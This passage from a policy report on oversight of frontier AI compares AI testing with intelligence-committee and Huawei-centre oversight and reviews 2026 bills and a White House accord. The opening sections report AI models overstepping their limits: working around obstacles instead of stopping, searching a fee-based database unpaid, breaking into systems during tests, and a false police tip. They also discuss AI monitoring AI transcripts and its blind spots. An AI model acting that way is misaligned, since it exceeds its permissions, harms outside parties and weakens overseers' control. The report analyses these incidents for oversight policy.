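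Anthropic says the effects were minimal and the behavior much less serious than the four break-ins it had reported earlier. It also says that in most cases Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. In one case, Claude searched a state agency's database without paying the fee. But as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the company didn't say how many incidents there were or estimate how often they happened. So outsiders can judge how serious the published examples are, but not how common such incidents are.

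The authorities seem to have learned of the cases mainly from Anthropic, which notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. No government is known to have discovered any of them through its own testing. A test before release probably wouldn't have helped with the police tip. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that had been on sale since October 2025, so it was hardly a priority for officials looking for new hacking or weapons skills. The trouble came from the instruction to carry out invented tasks on live websites, and testers would have had to test that setup to discover it.

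California's incident rules probably wouldn't have produced an earlier warning either. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but a loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. A false tip in a spam folder wouldn't meet that threshold. A narrow definition makes sense because minor reports could overwhelm a state office, but it also means that officials may not hear about a pattern of small failures until one of them does serious harm.

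### Searching millions of transcripts

Anthropic found most of these cases in a review that began in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Until then, Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins by its own models. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. One of the models was an internal research model, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. So an unreleased system can affect people outside the company while its developer believes it is confined to a test.

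After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four break-ins and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, although Claude was reviewing other Claude models and might share some of their blind spots.

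No government tester could read that much material. Each of the UK institute's staff of a little over 100 would have to read more than 80,000 flagged transcripts. Continuing oversight would have to rely largely on the company's own monitoring, with outsiders checking how well it works. They could plant examples of bad behavior to see whether the monitor finds them, or read a random sample of the transcripts it passed as harmless. They would also need to know which logs the company doesn't search. The fourth break-in was in transcripts that Anthropic had left out by mistake, so even a perfect monitor would have missed it.

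Rijo reports that by October, Anthropic had started scanning a larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, including its employees' use of Claude, and planned to report its findings. It had also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that a new blocking tool was reliable. The company says the tool stopped every case in the October report. The precaution is sensible, but it is harder to build a tool that also blocks new kinds of cases.

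### What officials may already know

The government may see more than it has told the public. The US center can assess models after release, so its evaluations may include repeat tests of updated versions. Some may also have covered internal-only models. The UK institute may be studying systems it hasn't named, as its results for the anonymous DERWENT model suggest. Some agencies also use frontier models in their own work and may notice changes that a visiting tester would miss.

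Officials and companies also talk outside the formal tests. About two weeks before the June export controls, the administration threatened Anthropic with similar measures. According to the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had learned that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The public heard about this only after the controls took effect. Similar conversations may well cover internal models, and a company that trusts an official might mention a worrying result months before it would put it in writing.

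The same episode shows that this kind of contact can be fragile. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides seemed to "speak in different languages". Informal warnings depend on people who get along and stay in their jobs, and the US center has lost two directors in 2026. The White House knew about Mythos's customers, but that doesn't show that it knew how Anthropic's researchers were using the model.

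So officials probably know more than the public record shows, especially about the largest companies. But a company can tell them only what it has noticed itself. An official who called Anthropic every week in early July would probably not have heard about the January break-in, because Anthropic hadn't found it yet.

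## How do these arrangements compare with established oversight of secret work?

For about 50 years, legislatures have supervised organizations that know far more than their overseers do. In the United States, two congressional committees hear the intelligence agencies' secrets. Britain has a similar parliamentary committee, and a senior judge serving as commissioner inspects how the agencies use their surveillance powers. Britain has also had cleared staff examine the products of a private company, Huawei, which is closer to what AI testers do. Each of these overseers had a power or right that AI testers lack, and each still missed something important or learned it years late.

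### The US intelligence committees

The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after congressional investigators exposed illegal spying on Americans and plots to kill foreign leaders. The committees' most important right comes from the National Security Act of 1947, as amended, which requires the president to make sure they are "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The heads of the intelligence agencies have a similar duty. They must also report significant failures and hand over material on intelligence activities that either committee requests for its work.

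The agencies therefore have to volunteer information, even about programs a committee hasn't heard of. The US center, by contrast, usually learns of a model because the developer chose to mention it.

The duty has limits. Officials may take into account the need to protect sensitive sources and methods. For covert action (secret operations to influence events abroad), the president may inform only eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. Under the act, the president doesn't need the committees' approval to start an activity. The committees' power comes mainly from Congress's control of the agencies' funding and its ability to change the law.

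The CIA's interrogation program after the September 11 attacks shows how little a duty to disclose can achieve when an agency resists it. According to the Senate committee's study, partly published in December 2014, the CIA was using harsh techniques on detainees by the summer of 2002. It told the committee's two leaders that September but did not brief the other members until September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program. In the meantime, CIA officials destroyed videotapes of some interrogations. The committee's staff eventually reviewed more than six million pages of records, but while they were working, CIA employees improperly searched their computer drives, as the agency's inspector general confirmed in 2014. Congress wrote new limits on interrogation into law in 2015, 13 years after the program began.

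Committee members may also know about a problem and be unable to tell anyone. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no. Wyden and other cleared overseers had known for years from classified briefings that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but secrecy rules kept Wyden from correcting the answer. The public found out that June from Edward Snowden, a contractor who unlawfully leaked the agency's documents, and the disclosure led Congress to end the bulk program two years later.

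### The British committee and commissioner

Britain's Parliament created the Intelligence and Security Committee in 1994 and strengthened it in the Justice and Security Act 2013. Its nine members come from both houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. The committee oversees the policies, spending, administration and operations of the country's three main intelligence agencies, but it generally can't examine ongoing operations. Ministers can withhold certain sensitive information from it. The prime minister sees each report before Parliament does and can remove material that would harm the agencies' work.

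These powers let a government obstruct the committee without breaking the law. In 2018 the committee cut short its inquiry into Britain's part in the mistreatment of detainees because the government wouldn't let it question the intelligence officers it wanted to hear from. In October 2019 it sent its report on Russian interference to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, who didn't clear it until after the December general election. The committee then had no members until July 2020, and the report came out nine months after Johnson received it. In 2023 the committee complained that it hadn't met a prime minister since December 2014.

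The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office was created by the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, has a narrower job and stronger powers. Most warrants for intercepting communications or hacking into devices need a minister's signature and then the approval of the commissioner or another senior judge. The commissioner's inspectors also visit the agencies to check how they use the material they collect. The commissioner can require documents and help from officials, and from telecommunications companies that the act can compel to assist with surveillance. British law therefore already gives one cleared overseer a right to information from private companies, though only about surveillance.

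Even so, MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, kept a serious problem from the commissioner for years. It was storing intercepted material without the safeguards the law required, and it told the commissioner only in February 2019. In the meantime, judges had approved warrants on the understanding that MI5 was handling the material properly. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance, found that MI5 had held data unlawfully since late 2014. Once the commissioner knew of the problem, there was an effective response available, because MI5 needed judges' approval for each new warrant. None of the AI testers described so far has comparable power, because a developer doesn't need their permission to start its next training run.

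### The Huawei center

Huawei, a Chinese company, began supplying equipment for Britain's phone and broadband networks in the 2000s. British officials worried that flaws in the equipment, accidental or deliberate, could let someone spy on the networks or shut them down. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Its staff held high-level British security clearances and examined Huawei's source code and equipment for weaknesses. Huawei employed them and paid for the facility.

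The Intelligence and Security Committee objected to this in 2013, arguing that a company's own employees shouldn't be responsible for checking its products. It wanted staff from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to do the work. A government review kept the staff on Huawei's payroll, partly because this gave them better access to the company's code and engineers. But the review gave GCHQ a leading part in choosing the senior managers. In 2014 the government created an oversight board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official, whose members included other government officials, British telecoms operators and Huawei itself. The board commissioned a yearly audit of whether the center was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and published an annual report from 2015 to 2021.

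In 2018 the board told the government that it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks from Huawei's equipment were under control. A year later it reported no material progress on the problems it had raised. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, which makes it very hard to be sure that a known flaw has been fixed everywhere. British officials attributed the defects in Huawei's equipment to poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted them. The center also struggled to show that the source code it had examined would produce exactly the software running on British networks. AI testers have the same difficulty when a developer retrains a model after a test.

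A company could thus open its most valuable code to cleared examiners, and a board could publish harsh conclusions about it without revealing the flaws to attackers. But the arrangement did not itself produce a decision about Huawei. In January 2020, after two years of "limited assurance", the government decided to let the company keep a limited role in Britain's new 5G networks. In July it reversed itself and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The government said it did so because new American export controls would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers and make its products harder to check. In that case, as with Anthropic's models in June 2026, an American trade rule had more immediate effect than years of careful testing.

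### Agencies and companies

Intelligence committees oversee agencies that the state created and pays for. If the CIA misleads Congress, Congress can cut the agency's budget or rewrite its powers. Merrow, the invented AI company from earlier sections, gets its money from investors and customers. It owns its Heron model, and it can go to court if officials demand too much. The government needs a legal basis to enter Merrow's offices or take its data, which it doesn't need for its own agencies.

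That makes the Huawei center the closer precedent for testing AI. Britain wanted to know about a technology it hadn't built, and Huawei agreed to an examination because it wanted to keep selling there. An American AI developer also wants the British market, but the US government has more influence over it because it can restrict exports and is a large customer.

The Huawei center differs from AI testing in at least two ways. Its staff could look for flaws by reading source code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, so AI testers have to rely mainly on how the model behaves. The center also examined products that operators had bought or might buy, so it had no reason to inspect anything Huawei's researchers used only among themselves. A similar center for AI would therefore miss models used only inside a company unless someone extended its remit to cover them.

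The intelligence committees are the better model for closing that gap, because agencies must tell them about programs that no outsider has asked about. An AI version would require a company to report every frontier model it trains, and would permanently station cleared examiners there, under a board that publishes what it can.

Congress may already be entitled to some of the AI test results. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so its director must keep the two congressional intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities. Testing a company's model under the June 2026 executive order may not count as an intelligence activity, and the agency could argue that the work is part of its separate job of protecting government networks. If it does count, the committees can ask for the results now. The US center, in the Commerce Department, has no equivalent duty to inform the committees.

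### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the accord that the White House reached with developers in September.

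| | Who examines the models? | When? | What can the government do? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Depends on the final text | Block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Summary published November 19 |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Before release | Refuse a license | Introduced December 3 |
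| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal or external deployment | Set standards, block release, issue emergency orders | Discussion draft |
| White House accord | Company staff and auditors the companies hire | No fixed stage | No enforcement mechanism announced | Signed September 29 |

The SAFE AI Act would fill the most gaps. Its evaluators would work for the government and test models before companies used them internally. In the earlier example, they would see Heron before Merrow's researchers started using it on March 1, three months earlier than under the executive order. The draft would also let the US center require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for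 unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, make their case in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs argues that companies are writing their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Celeste Maloy, the Republican, argues more modestly that developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. The incidents of 2026 support both points, especially Jacobs's, because several of the models involved weren't products when they caused trouble.

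Much would depend on the definition of internal deployment. If it included every trial of a checkpoint, the evaluators would have more to test than they could handle. Merrow could use a checkpoint for months before anyone tested it if the definition covered only the finished model. Evaluators who worked in the building could probably settle many unclear cases by talking to the engineers, but people who share an office with a company for years may become reluctant to embarrass it.

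A more serious objection is that the government could misuse these powers. The administration spent much of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic, and a commerce secretary able to block any model could treat one company much more harshly than its rivals. The sponsors promise due process, which the June export controls lacked. How well that would protect an unpopular company depends partly on whether it could appeal to a court before an order took effect.

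The draft would also take effect slowly. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Anthropic kept up its 2026 pace, it would release about seven more versions of Mythos before the evaluators arrived.

### Private verifiers or government testers?

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would leave most of the testing to independent verification organizations, private bodies that check a developer's models. The idea goes back at least to a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That draft would have given the US center $100 million a year, nearly seven times its 2026 budget, to write standards and oversee the verifiers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. It relied entirely on audits after training and gave no agency a veto over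 release. A developer that failed to report a hazard would have faced a $1 million penalty per violation.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or roughly that many calculations, counting later substantial modifications as well as the original run, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company became a frontier developer as soon as it started training such a model, so Merrow would be covered whether or not it ever sold Heron. Counting operations gives a company less room to argue about whether a model is "major", but a developer that found a much more efficient way to train could build a dangerous model below the threshold.

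The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the July bill, noted that the bill also went further than the June draft by allowing the government to suspend a model's development or deployment. But it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revision of November 19 no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, said the full text would come later.

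Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verifiers, supports the July version. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, he argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so it would be a mistake to lock in detailed rules. Competing verifiers could improve their tests every month, provided the government held them accountable for what happened afterwards. That is an advantage over a government office that may need a year to hire a specialist.

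The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a blueprint that also relied on private assessors, takes the other side of the argument. It argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could examine them itself, perhaps faster than it could build a new industry of assessors, and with more independence. It adds that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with the releases.

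I think the institute has the better argument for national security tests. A verifier that depends on five customers has a strong reason to keep them happy, and a license doesn't remove that reason unless the regulator also assigns verifiers to companies. Private verifiers would also need clearances and classified facilities, at least for nuclear questions. They make more sense for checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which requires patience and good access but little classified information.

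Industry groups object to both kinds of examiner. When the June draft came out, Patrick Hedger of the trade association NetChoice warned that its audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The concern is fair, because every additional organization that holds a company's secrets is another target for spies. But Huawei let cleared staff at the Huawei center read its source code for years, which suggests that the risk is manageable.

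Who runs the regulator also matters. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill would put a new under secretary in charge whom the commerce secretary could appoint without Senate confirmation. The department's other under secretaries need confirmation. A hearing would at least let senators ask a nominee how they would handle an unwelcome finding. All three bills would also put the regulator in a department whose main job is to promote American business. The British surveillance commissioner, a judge outside the agencies and the departments that direct them, is more independent than any official these bills would create.

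### Licensing and the prospects for a law

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A licensing law could well be fairer. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had releases delayed or withdrawn under unpublished rules. Under a licensing law, a developer would know that it needed a license and could find out the conditions. It would also have to show that its model was safe enough, so officials wouldn't have to discover a danger within 30 days.

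A mistake by the licensing office would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, and large companies can withstand a delay better than small ones. A license for release would also do little about a model that a company never releases. Schiff seems aware of this. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and wanted a law that applied to all of these companies. Monitors who stayed on site might notice a model used only internally, even if the license didn't cover it.

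None of the three is close to becoming law. The July FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no vote on it. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help the proposals. But Duball reported that President Trump opposed federal legislation as of late September, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

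### A British statute

The British government promised in the King's Speech of July 2024 to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system by saying that it already delivers early access, which is a reasonable argument for waiting. A law that damaged relations with three American companies could lose Britain more access than it gained.

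The same argument looked weaker after the US government interrupted the access in September 2026. A British law couldn't have prevented the interruption, but it could still help within Britain, for example by requiring any company that uses an advanced model there to tell the government. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be the obvious company to start with.

As eWeek points out, a testing law would have to specify whether testers examine only a model or the whole agent, including its tools, passwords and permission to run code. The incidents during the UK institute's July tests are a reason to examine the whole agent, since a model without internet access couldn't have created fake accounts. But an agent's tools can change every week, so a law covering the whole agent would need either constant retesting or a clear rule about which changes require a new test.

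Britain's experience with Huawei suggests that a voluntary arrangement can lead to a law, though slowly. Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in 2021, 11 years after the center opened. The act lets ministers order network operators to restrict or remove a supplier's equipment, and they used it against Huawei in 2022.

Letting the Intelligence and Security Committee oversee the UK institute's classified testing would be an improvement, and it might not need a new law. The committee can oversee security work outside the three main agencies if it and the prime minister agree to add that work to a written memorandum. Its nine parliamentarians could then ask which companies had refused access, a question that ministers have declined to answer in public. However, the institute now sits in the Cabinet Office, and the committee has complained that its own staff belong to that department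 too. The committee would be better placed to examine the institute if it first moved its staff out of the department.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has instead turned to a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. Microsoft, which has testing agreements with both governments, did not sign. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor check whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to review the reports, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

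Administration officials and the companies agreed on dates at a December 3 meeting, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

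The accord has two advantages over the bills. It is fast, with its last deadline four months after the signing, and it applies to how models behave inside a company. Its controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, and they don't depend on a release date. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the accord as a start. House Speaker Mike Johnson justified not legislating yet by saying that advances in AI had made an earlier House report on the subject obsolete. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord leaves room for innovation in safety as well as in capabilities.

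Critics doubt that companies will regulate themselves when doing so becomes expensive. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a wide range of other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. They argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose, and asked for mandatory, independent audits and government standards, as well as examination of models before companies deploy them internally. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the risks.

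The administration has announced no penalty for a company that breaks the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. It isn't clear what the committee would be entitled to see, and the announced terms don't require auditors to send their reports to the government. An auditor could find that a company uses a dangerous model without adequate controls and tell only the board that approved that use.

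In this respect the accord resembles the Huawei center from 2010 to 2013, when the company paid the examiners and no outside board reported on their work. Britain improved that arrangement without passing a law or taking the examiners off Huawei's payroll. It set up a board chaired by an intelligence official, had someone audit the examiners' independence, and published the conclusions every year. The White House could ask for the same before the January deadline.
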